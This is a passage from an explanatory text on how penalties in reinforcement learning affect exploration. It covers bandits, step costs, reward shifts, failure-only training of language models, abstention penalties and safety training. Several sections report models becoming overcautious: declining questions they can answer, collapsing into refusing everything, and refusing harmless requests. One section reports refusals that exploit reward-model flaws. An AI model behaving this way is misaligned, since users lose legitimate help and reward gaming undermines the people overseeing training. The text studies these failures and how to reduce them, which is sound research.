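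A rising penalty helps an agent that needs time to become skilled, but it doesn't help the greedy gambler, which can't get better at avoiding losses. With a learning rate of 0.5, any loss of more than 3 makes that agent abandon the gamble, since its estimate never exceeds 5. If the designer raised the loss gradually from 0 to 20, the agent would give up no later than its first loss of more than 3.

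In the climbing game, a rising penalty could let the team keep a good policy but might not help the team find it. If both −30s were replaced by 0 and A picked at random, B would average 4.3 from middle and 3.7 from high. B would tend towards middle, and A would follow. But if the team had already learned to pick high, it would have no reason to change when the penalty returned. With both agents still picking at random 10% of the time, A would average 9.3 from high and 0.4 from low.

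## Penalties that make agents explore more

On the invisible path, a penalty of 1/128 per fall was enough to stop agents exploring. In other tasks, penalties have made agents try more options, and positive rewards have made them settle on one too early. The effect depends on which actions bring the penalty and what alternatives the agent has.

### Optimistic starting values

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly among three actions, A, B and C, with rewards of −1, −2 and −3. Its estimate of each action's reward starts at 0, its learning rate is 0.5, and it always takes the action with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random. If it tries C first, its estimate for C falls to −1.5. A and B are still at 0, so it tries one of them next. If it picks B, its estimate for B falls to −1, and it then tries A, whose estimate falls to −0.5. The agent has now tried every action, and it keeps choosing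 A, the best one, because its estimate for A approaches −1 without dropping below its estimate for B.

If the designer adds 4 to every reward, the actions give 3, 2 and 1. An agent that tries C first now raises its estimate for C to 0.5, above its estimates of 0 for A and B. It keeps choosing C as the estimate rises towards 1, and never tries A or B. Each agent settles on whichever action it tried first, so these agents earn 2 per step on average when they could earn 3.

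Neither agent explores at random. The first tries every action because its starting estimates are too high, so each action it tries ends up with a lower estimate than the untried ones. This is optimistic initialisation, which also works with positive rewards. If the estimates started at 4, the agent with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 would try all three actions. If they started at −10, the agent with negative rewards would stick with its first choice. Whether an agent explores this way depends on whether the rewards are below its starting estimates, as the equivalence between reward shifts and starting values implies.

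Optimism gets the agent to try each action, but not necessarily often enough. If A usually gave −1 but happened to give −20 on the first try, the agent's estimate of A would fall to −10 and it would settle on B. The hot stove effect can still occur once the optimism has worn off.

### Step costs and search time

In a task with many steps, a step cost can make an agent search systematically. Suppose a robot must cross a row of 20 squares. In each square, one button moves it forward and another sends it back to the first square. If its only reward is 1 for reaching the end, all its value estimates stay at 0 until it gets there, so it presses buttons at random. It needs 20 correct presses in a row, which takes about 2.1 million presses on average.

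If each press instead gives a reward of −1, with a learning rate of 1 and no discounting, the robot always finishes in fewer than 700 presses. An estimate of −3 then means that the end is at least three presses away. The robot presses the button that could still lead to the end soonest, and that button's estimate falls if the end turns out to be further away. No estimate can fall below the negative of the true distance, so the robot eventually stops pressing wrong buttons.

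Earlier work had concluded that the search time of an agent with no prior knowledge often grew exponentially with the size of the task, unless the designer added something to the learning method. *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) proved that, for tasks in which each action always has the same effect, a simple change in the rewards or the starting values was enough to avoid this. Their later paper, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), specifies the change in rewards as a penalty for each action. It also shows that the agent can search faster still if it learns what its actions do or already knows something about the layout.

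Step penalties work less well where a robot can get stuck. Koenig and Liu (2000), in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, compared them with rewards for reaching the goal in tasks with traps, such as staircases for indoor robots. They point out that reaching the goal often matters more than reaching it quickly in these tasks. Without discounting, a robot stuck at the bottom of a staircase is penalised at every step forever, so any route with a chance of a fall has an infinite expected penalty. If every route has some risk, a route with a 1% chance of a fall scores the same as one with a 50% chance. With a reward for reaching the goal instead, the safer route scores higher.

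### Reward shifts in deep Q-learning

Sun and colleagues tested whether reward shifts also affect exploration when a neural network stores the estimates. They began with a simpler Q-learning agent in a maze, where the only reward was 1 for reaching the opposite corner. Subtracting a constant from every reward helped the agent learn faster and worked better than a bonus for rarely visited squares. In the study's preprint, *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022), the shift made little difference in mazes of size 2, 5 and 10, where ε-greedy exploration was enough, but it helped in mazes of size 15 and 20.

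The main exploration tests used DQN on five tasks, with ten runs each. In one task, a car had to build up momentum to climb a hill, and in the other four, an agent had to navigate small grids. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward improved learning. The preprint also reports combining a novelty bonus with reward shifts from −0.05 to −10. Shifts between −1 and −2.5 helped considerably, while much larger ones made the agent explore so much that it learned more slowly.

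Without a shift, the novelty bonus made DQN perform worse. Sun and colleagues explain that almost everything is new at the start, so a bonus of up to 1 acts much like adding 1 to every reward. This makes the agent prefer actions it has already tried, as in the example with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. When they subtracted 1 from the bonus so that it was never positive, DQN did better than it did without a bonus.

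The preprint also compares positive and negative shifts on harder control tasks. In one, a simulated running robot earned 1 point for each step on which it moved fast enough. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward sped up learning, and adding 0.5 slowed it down. In another, where a simulated humanoid learned to walk, a shift of −5 raised its final score by about 60% and a shift of +5 lowered it. The humanoid result is harder to interpret because a fall ends the episode, so the shift could also have changed which policy was best.

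The same pattern appeared with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target or push an object to one. The standard rewards for these tasks are −1 for each step until the arm succeeds and 0 afterwards. Changing them to 0 and 1 made learning much slower. The preprint suggests this explains why designers had already found that the negative version works better. However, each arm task was run only four times.

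A positive shift can help when the agent has to learn from fixed records and can't explore. Such an agent may overestimate an action that is missing from the records, and it can't correct the mistake by trying the action. Sun and colleagues found that adding a constant, usually 8, to the rewards improved learning from records of simulated robots, while a negative shift made it worse. The best constant varied between tasks, and they had no theory for choosing it.

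Later experiments suggest that a neural network's initially optimistic estimates can fall too early. For a negative shift to encourage exploration, the estimates for untried actions have to stay high while those for tried actions fall. Sun and colleagues assume that estimates for very unfamiliar actions stay near 0. But in Mani and colleagues' island environment, the DQN agent soon had low estimates for every square, so it had little reason to prefer unvisited ones.

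### Training language models only on their failures

Penalties can also keep a language model's answers varied. Developers often train models on mathematics by having them write several answers to each problem, checking them with a program, and making the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. This usually makes the model more accurate on its first try, but it can also make its answers more alike. The model may then do worse than before training when it has many tries at a hard problem.

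Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two halves of this training. Using 7,500 problems and eight answers per problem, they trained one copy of a model only on its correct answers, with a reward of 1, and another only on its wrong answers, with a reward of −1. They also tested a mixture in which correct answers had a tenth of the usual weight. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, solved at least once in 1 or 256 tries:

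| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, standard method (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct answers at a tenth | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training only on failures raised first-try accuracy on MATH by 12.5 percentage points without reducing the share of problems the model could solve in 256 tries. Training only on successes lowered that share by 5.7 points. The AIME results are less certain because the test has only 30 problems, and the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% amounts to two problems. Zhu and colleagues also measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible continuations. It stayed close to its original level in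 the model trained on failures and dropped quickly in the model trained on successes.

The mechanism is that a model's probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one raises others. For each possible next piece of text v, the model computes a score zᵥ, which it converts into a probability pᵥ. When the model produces y in a wrong answer, training changes the scores in proportion to

−p_y(1 − p_y) for y itself

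pᵥ × p_y for every other option v

Suppose a model begins a problem with method A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. A leads to a wrong answer, while B and C can both lead to the right one. These are the probabilities after one update with a learning rate of 1:

| Update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Penalise A | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| Reward B | 44% | 37% | 19% |
| Penalise C | 53% | 31% | 16% |

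Penalising the bad method, A, makes both good methods, B and C, more likely, whereas rewarding B makes C less likely even though C also works. The penalty shifts probability mostly towards options the model already considered plausible. It also stops changing the model's answers to a problem once they are all correct, while training on successes keeps reinforcing answers the model has already mastered. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes much of the loss of variety in standard training to this continued reinforcement, which no longer helps the model solve new problems.

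The last row of the table shows that a penalty can also narrow the model's choices. If C happens to fail on one attempt, penalising it makes the model rely more on A, which was already its most likely choice. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in training in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Giving more weight to penalties on likely pieces of text raised entropy, while doing so for unlikely ones lowered it.

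Tang and colleagues also repeated the failure-only training on three models. A version of Qwen2.5-Math did about as well as it did with standard training when it had 32 tries per problem. A model already trained on another model's reasoning got worse, and a general model, Qwen3-8B-Base, made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. High entropy therefore doesn't guarantee useful exploration. On Qwen2.5-Math, the best balance they tested gave correct answers half the weight of wrong ones.

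Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, reduced the weight of training on successes to a tenth. With 16 tries, Qwen2.5-Math-7B then solved 92.8% of MATH problems, compared with 90.3% under standard training. To test whether randomness alone explained the gain, they trained another copy with a reward for entropy until its entropy was about the same as the first copy's. The second copy solved only 88.4% and often produced repetitive text. Reducing the weight of successes also helped a Llama model, but with 256 tries every trained version of that model did worse than the original.

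This training can be unstable. Yu and colleagues describe two runs with identical settings, one fairly stable and one that collapsed after about 78 steps. They suggest that penalising some wrong answers can make the model more likely to give another wrong answer it already favours. However, their derivation assumes that the model never gives the same answer twice in a batch, which is unlikely for an answer it strongly favours. Zhu and colleagues also saw performance decline after hundreds of steps of training on failures alone, but not when they included successes at a tenth of the weight.

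The kind of failure may matter too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

### Penalising repetition in language agents

A language agent that acts over many steps can get stuck repeating a useless action. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), Dupty, Guo and colleagues tried to prevent this by penalising repeated observations. Their main test was ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as cooling a mug and putting it in a coffee machine. The agent had up to 50 steps, and it lost 1/40 of the reward for success each time the simulation returned a message the agent had already seen in that episode.

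In ALFWorld, every impossible action returns the same message, "Nothing happens." The first such message in an episode is new, so the agent receives no penalty. Every later impossible action brings a penalty, even if the agent has never tried it before. The penalty therefore discourages some new attempts as well as repetition.

To measure the effect, Dupty and colleagues trained two copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 100 steps, one with the penalty and one without. All other settings were the same, and they tested both on 128 episodes in familiar rooms and 128 in new ones:

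| Measure | Familiar rooms, no penalty | Familiar rooms, penalty | New rooms, no penalty | New rooms, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.1% | 57.8% | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Repeated observations | 59.3% | 37.0% | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Different locations visited | 4.7 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Target object found | 76.6% | 87.5% | 64.8% | 85.9% |

The penalised agent visited more places in fewer steps, and its task completion rate was about 18 percentage points higher in both sets of rooms. In one new room, both agents picked up a mug they had to cool. The penalised agent took it to the fridge and finished in eight steps. The other kept trying to go to where it already was, and 31 of its 50 steps returned "Nothing happens."

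Dupty and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Training runs with the same settings can turn out very differently, as the two runs by Yu and colleagues did. During training, though, repeated observations dropped before success increased, which is consistent with exploration causing the improvement.

The size of the penalty also mattered. A penalty of 1/100 of the success reward had no clear effect, and one of 1/10 made training unstable. At 1/10, an agent that repeated 30 observations would lose three times what it could gain by completing the task.

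The evidence is weaker for WebShop, a simulated online shop. After longer training, the penalised agent completed 78.3% of tasks, compared with a published 65.0% for a competing method. But 41% of its steps were still repetitive, against 43% for the competing method, so less repetition probably explains little of the higher completion rate.

### Why these penalties did not stop exploration

Relative to the reward for success, the penalty in ALFWorld was more than three times as large as the one on the invisible path. Yet it made the agent explore more, because it applied to repeated observations, which standing still would also have produced. The agent could avoid the penalty only by finding something new or completing the task, whereas an agent on the invisible path could avoid its penalty by staying on familiar squares.

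The other cases also lack an option without a penalty. In the three-action example, every action has a negative reward, so the agent's estimate for each action it tries falls below its estimates for those it hasn't tried. The robot with 20 squares to cross receives a penalty for every press, including those that take it back to the start. A language model trained on its failures receives the same −1 for declining to answer as for a wrong answer.

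Adding an action with no penalty can reverse the effect. Suppose the robot with 20 squares to cross can also wait without a penalty. Its estimate for waiting stays at 0, while its estimates for both buttons in the first square fall below 0 after a few failed attempts. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will then wait forever. If the end of the row gives a reward of 100, crossing has a return of 80, but the robot stops trying before it reaches the end.

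## Language models penalised for wrong answers

A language model that can decline a question can avoid a penalty by declining, much like the car that can stay parked. Penalising wrong answers can teach the model to decline questions it would probably get wrong, as the designer intends, but it can also teach the model to decline questions it can answer. Some models have ended up declining every question.

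### The scoring rule and its threshold

The rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining (for example by replying "I don't know") and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the size of the penalty. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

| Penalty λ | Answering pays above |
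|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 100 | 99% |

This is the parked car's calculation again, with a prize of 1 and a crash penalty of λ.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose penalties of this kind to discourage hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They compare language models to students guessing at hard exam questions. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. With λ at 1, the same guess scores −0.9 on average. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai's co-author Santosh Vempala suggests choosing the penalty to match the confidence the situation requires. To make a model answer only when it is at least 75% sure, the penalty should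 be 0.75/0.25 = 3.

### Penalties stated in the prompt

The simplest way to apply the rule is to tell the model about it. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) did this with 11 leading models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They told each model that the penalty for a wrong answer was 1, 5, 25 or 100 and asked it to maximise its expected score.

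The models hardly responded to the penalties. On school mathematics problems, they almost never abstained at any penalty. On 1,273 medical questions, none of the 11 models ever abstained. A model that answers everything and gets 90% right scores an average of −9.1 per question when the penalty is 100, although it could score 0 by always abstaining. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned that "I don't know" was the safest reply to an ambiguous problem about salaries, but then gave a wrong number.

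Graduate-level science questions were a partial exception. GPT-4o abstained on 5% of them with no stated penalty and on 21% with a penalty of 100. The 21% rate was still far too low, because no model got more than about three quarters of these questions right, and with a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 99%. Newer models may respond better to stated penalties.

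### Training with the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with the rule itself. They used 80,000 puzzles in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model had to work out which characters were liars. They trained six copies, with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20.

With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, it abstained on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones, and wrong answers fell to a few per cent at most. The model had learned to identify the puzzles it was likely to get wrong.

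Around step 80 of training, the copy with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of easy puzzles. By step 300 it abstained on only 10% of the easy puzzles, but still on more than 95% of the hard ones. The copy with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on everything.

The recovery probably depended on the few puzzles the model still answered. Each training step used 256 puzzles with eight attempts at each, and about two thirds of the puzzles were easy. At 97% abstention, the model still answered easy puzzles about 40 times per step, and the rewards for correct answers gave it evidence that answering them was worthwhile. A model that always abstains gets no such evidence.

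At a penalty of 20, a model could score higher than the 0 it would get by abstaining on everything. The copy trained at a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 per puzzle when Mohamadi and colleagues graded it at a penalty of 20. The copy trained at 20 therefore failed to learn a better policy that a model of its size could carry out. Training lasted only 312 steps, so that copy might have recovered later.

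### Mathematics and medicine

The results on competition mathematics were less extreme. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, and tested it on 2,538 problems from the two hardest levels of the MATH collection:

| Penalty λ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
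| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and lowered the share of correct ones by less than one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 lowered the share of wrong answers by 2.4 points but the share of correct ones by 19.

Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether the models abstained on the right problems by checking how many of those problems the unpenalised model could solve. It solved 34% of the problems that the model with a penalty of 1 usually declined, and 75% of those that the model with a penalty of 10 usually declined. Declining the second group was still better than answering all of it, because 75% is well below the 91% threshold.

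On some puzzles, but not all, the model with a penalty of 10 was more cautious than the penalty justified. On two puzzles, the unpenalised model was right 86% and 88% of the time, and the penalised model always abstained, which is correct for a threshold of 91%. On three others, the unpenalised model was right at least 98% of the time, yet the penalised model abstained on about 70% to 80% of attempts. It sometimes began with the same reasoning as the unpenalised model, then wrote that it was stuck and stopped before reaching the solution. Those words alone do not show anything like fear.

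In the medical tests, by contrast, near-total abstention may have been the right response. Without a penalty, Qwen3-1.7B got only half of the multiple-choice questions right. With a penalty of 5, it answered 7% of them and got 87% of those right, and with a penalty of 10, it abstained on 99.6%. None of the medical models reached the 91% accuracy that a penalty of 10 requires, even on the questions they answered.

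A designer can recover some of the lost answers by asking several models in turn, starting with the most cautious and moving to the next whenever one abstains. On MATH, using all five models this way answered 90.0% of problems correctly and 10.0% wrongly, with an average of 1.6 queries per problem. Leaving out the unpenalised model gave 88.5% correct and 6.9% wrong, close to the results of the model with a penalty of 1 on its own.

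Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to train a single model for every situation by varying the penalty during training and stating it in the prompt. Raising the stated penalty from 0 to 10 changed the model's abstention rate by only 8 percentage points, compared with a 34-point difference between the separately trained models.

### When abstaining is worth more, or never tried

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, fixed the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied the reward r for abstaining. Answering then pays when p − (1 − p) > r, or p > (1 + r)/2. They trained two models on medical questions:

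| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite 2B abstained | Qwen 4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Before training, and with no option to abstain, Granite got 47% of the questions right and Qwen got 68%. The same reward therefore made Granite, the weaker model, stop answering, and made Qwen answer selectively. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

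On mathematics, Granite had the opposite problem. It answered "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. After training, 34% of its answers were wrong and it never abstained.

Jha and colleagues then taught the model to abstain before reinforcement learning, by training it on examples that answered "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of 0, this version abstained on 96% of problems and solved 2%, earning an average reward of about 0. The version that never abstained solved 66% and would have averaged 0.32 under the same reward scheme. Jha and colleagues suggest that the preliminary training contained too many "I don't know" labels and that reinforcement learning could not reverse the effect.

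### Why a model can stop answering everything

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain mathematically how a penalty can silence a model even on questions it can answer. They consider a model that first decides whether to answer. It computes a score v from the question and answers with probability

σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ)

A score of 0 gives a 50% chance of answering, and a score of −4.6 gives 1%.

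Let m be the expected score of answering, (1 + λ)p − λ. The expected reward is then σ(v) × m, and training changes v in proportion to its slope:

σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × m

Developers usually add a second force, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. It comes from a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. If the original score was v₀ and the penalty has weight β, the pull is

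σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × β(v₀ − v)

The last part grows as v falls. But the first part, which also appears in the reward's slope, approaches 0 as the model gets closer to abstaining every time.

Take a penalty of 4.5, which puts the threshold at 82%, and a question the model gets right 30% of the time. Answering has an expected score of −2.85. If the model originally answered 88% of the time and β is 0.01, the two forces are:

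| Chance of answering | Push from the reward | Pull towards the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | −0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.71 | 0.0050 |
| 1% | −0.028 | 0.00065 |
| 0.01% | −0.00029 | 0.000011 |

Abstaining is the right choice for this question, so the fading forces do no harm. The trouble comes when the same parameters also set v for questions the model should answer. Suppose the model gets 80% of its training questions right a quarter of the time, for an expected score of −3.125 each, and the other 20% right 95% of the time, for 0.725 each. If a single v governed them all, the average would be

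0.8 × (−3.125) + 0.2 × 0.725 = −2.36

Training would lower v for every question, including the good ones. Once v is very low, correct answers to the good questions barely raise it, because the shared factor shrinks their influence too. A real model can partly distinguish the two kinds of question, but Che and colleagues prove that a similar collapse can occur when the model's scores have a common component and its signal for separating questions has a limited range.

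Separate parameters would prevent this. If every question had its own v, the two forces would balance at

v = v₀ + m/β

With the same β of 0.01, v would settle 72.5 above its original value for a good question and 312.5 below it for a bad one. The model would answer good questions and decline bad ones, and the bad questions could not affect the good ones. The model might make the wrong choice only on questions very close to the threshold.

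Slightly strengthening the KL penalty that keeps the model close to the original may not help. If the original model answers 88% of questions, abstaining on everything gives a KL divergence of only 2.1, which is a penalty of 0.021 when β is 0.01. In the mixed example, abstaining on everything raises the average reward by about 2.1 points per question. Measuring the divergence in the reverse direction would prevent complete abstention, because the penalty would grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero, but the standard training method does not do this.

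The average reward can also mislead a designer. It rises from a negative number towards 0 as the model stops answering, so the training curve seems to show steady improvement.

In this theory, a model can collapse only if answering everything would give it a negative average score. The puzzle results of Mohamadi and colleagues fit this. Their unpenalised model was right on 84% of puzzles, so answering everything would average just above 0 with a penalty of 5, but −0.76 with a penalty of 10 and −2.36 with a penalty of 20. The penalty of 10 produced the temporary collapse, and the penalty of 20 produced the lasting one. But a negative average doesn't guarantee a collapse. Answering every medical question with a penalty of 2 would have averaged about −0.5, and the model trained at that penalty still answered 21% of them.

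### How normalisation can erase the penalty

Many developers train language models with GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Che and colleagues show that this division can completely cancel the effect of the penalty's size.

Suppose seven of a group's eight responses abstain and one is wrong. With a penalty of 10, the average reward is −1.25 and the standard deviation is 3.31, so the wrong answer's normalised reward is (−10 + 1.25)/3.31 = −2.65. With a penalty of 1, it is (−1 + 0.125)/0.331, which is also −2.65. A single correct answer among seven abstentions would get +2.65. Right and wrong answers therefore count equally, as they would with a penalty of 1, and training favours answering when the chance of being correct is above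 50%, instead of above 91%.

This happens only when a model abstains so often that groups rarely contain more than one answer. At higher answer rates, the penalty still discourages the model from answering questions between the two thresholds. Its answer rate on those questions can settle at about one divided by the group size, so the group size, which the designer chose for other reasons, determines how often the model abstains. Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division, so their penalties kept their intended sizes.

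### Two models that stopped answering

Che and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on short factual questions. They set the threshold at 82%. On about 80% of the training questions the model was seldom right, and on the other 20% it was right at least 90% of the time. The model had to begin with one of two words, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could directly read its probability of answering. They used a training method that does not normalise by the standard deviation.

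The smaller model was trained three times. On 500 good questions kept out of training, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten steps, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.002%. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

A control run removed the reward signal from the bad questions and kept everything else the same. The median stayed at 100% throughout, which shows that the reward signal from the bad questions had caused the collapse on the good ones. At the end of training, the push from the reward had fallen to 0 in the silenced models, compared with 108 in the control. The pull towards the original model was below 0.0000000002 in the silenced models.

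The larger model was more cautious at the start, answering only about half of the good questions when it could refuse. Its median probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps, to around 0.01%, and stayed there for roughly 6,000 steps. The median then recovered to 100% between steps 6,300 and 7,900, but the average reached only 65%, so the model still left many good questions unanswered. If training had stopped at step 6,000, the collapse would have looked permanent. Che and colleagues ran this experiment only once.

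They had deliberately chosen a mixture of questions that would produce a collapse. Their model also had to choose at the first word, whereas the model in the tests by Mohamadi and colleagues reasoned about a problem before deciding whether to abstain. Che and colleagues point out that other researchers have reduced hallucinations with a penalty of 1 without causing runaway refusal. They suggest that answering every question may have had a positive average score in those cases.

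### A compulsory confidence report

Che and colleagues' solution is to remove abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1. Its reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the weight on being correct. After training, the designer applies the threshold, showing the answer only if c is above λ/(1 + λ).

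Because of the squared term, the model does best by reporting its actual chance of being right. If it is right 70% of the time, reporting 0.7 loses 0.21 on average, reporting 1 loses 0.3 and reporting 0 loses 0.7. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the reported confidence c is 2(p − c), where p is the chance of being right, and it does not vanish when the model reports very low confidence. The model also keeps answering, so training always produces evidence about which questions it can solve.

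The weight α on the reward for correctness has to exceed 1. Without that reward, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, but it could score 1 by answering everything wrongly and reporting 0. With α at 2, the model averages 1.39 if it tries to answer correctly and reports 0.3, which is more than the 1 it would get for deliberately wrong answers.

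With this reward, the smaller model's coverage (the share of good questions on which its confidence passed the threshold) rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. Che and colleagues again trained the larger model only once, and it finished with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. They read confidence from the model's internal state with a small added component, so they did not test whether the model could report its confidence equally well in words.

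Training a model directly to abstain can work better than training it to state its confidence, provided the training does not collapse. On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models with one trained to state its confidence in words. When they applied the threshold for a penalty of 10, the confidence model got 43% right and 2.6% wrong, while their own model got 63% right and 2.8% wrong. With no penalty, the two methods did about equally well.

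### Stacked penalties

A model can also become overcautious when several small penalties add up. Krishnan and Evans (2025) describe this in *RLNVR*, where they trained a model with half a billion parameters to write social media posts about news articles. Good posts typically earned between 0.1 and 0.8 points. Copying the prompt, repetition, lack of variety and other faults each carried a penalty of 0.1 to 0.3, and one post could incur several.

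After about 100 steps in an early run, all eight posts in each batch became identical, consisting of the article's title and a link. As the penalties accumulated in later versions, the model began to repeat its own instructions. Krishnan and Evans conclude that it had learned to avoid penalties rather than to write well. They cut the penalties by 60% to 75% and recommend that the largest possible total penalty be no more than half of a typical reward.

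This account is anecdotal, since Krishnan and Evans did not run a controlled comparison. They also reworded the instructions, which could have stopped the repetition by itself. Their figures are inconsistent, because they give 0.85 as both the total that caused the problem and the total after the reduction. One of the penalties was for copying the prompt, so avoiding penalties explains the copying only if the check for copying missed it.

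A simpler explanation for why the identical posts persisted is that when every response in a group earns the same reward, subtracting the average leaves 0 for each, which gives training no signal to change the model. A model can therefore get stuck in a poor habit even if the penalties did not favour it.

### Refusing harmless requests

Penalties for harmful answers can have a similar side effect, called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A model with stronger safety training may refuse because the request resembles a violent one. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also describes exaggerated refusal as a side effect of stronger safety training, and cites evidence that models often react to a request's wording rather than to harmful intent.

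Models can learn to refuse harmless requests without any penalty. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on harmful requests paired with refusals associated refusal with the harmless phrases in those requests as well as the harmful ones. An ordinary request containing the same phrases could then trigger a refusal, much as the island agent's experience of water lowered its estimates for dry land. A training method that took these phrases into account better balanced resisting attempts to bypass the safety training with answering harmless requests.

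Some over-refusal comes from errors in the reward. Developers often train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lists overly cautious refusals among its examples of responses that exploit flaws in such a reward model.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the training method is not solely to blame for over-refusal, because developers also decide which requests the training data should treat as unsafe. It adds that over-refusal has become less common as developers have learned to measure and control it, usually by changing the data.

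Developers can also change the reward so that refusing is no longer an easy way to score well. OpenAI's method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) scores each response for both safety and helpfulness. An unsafe response gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is, and a safe but unhelpful response gets a low one. When the model cannot safely do what the user asked, it can still earn a high reward by offering a safe alternative, which usually scores better than a bare refusal.

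In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) trained a model on both harmful and harmless requests, because a model trained only on harmful requests and rewarded only for safe answers could earn the maximum reward by refusing everything. They rewarded helpfulness on the harmless requests. On the harmful ones, they gave one reward for exploring a harmful interpretation in the model's reasoning and another for a safe final answer, so that the model would examine an ambiguous request before deciding whether to refuse.

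Kim and Kumar had to reward the reasoning and the answer separately. When they applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole response, harmful reasoning kept increasing, spread to harmless requests and made the answers less helpful. With separate rewards, their 1.5-billion-parameter model balanced safety and over-refusal better than the other open models of its size that they tested. It performed about as well as a 7-billion-parameter model trained with an earlier method.

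## Agents built with a separate fear signal

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent adds its penalties and rewards into one total, so a large enough reward can cancel any penalty. Some designers instead give the agent a separate mechanism for learning about danger. They often call this mechanism fear because it predicts harm and steers the agent away from it.

### Intrinsic fear

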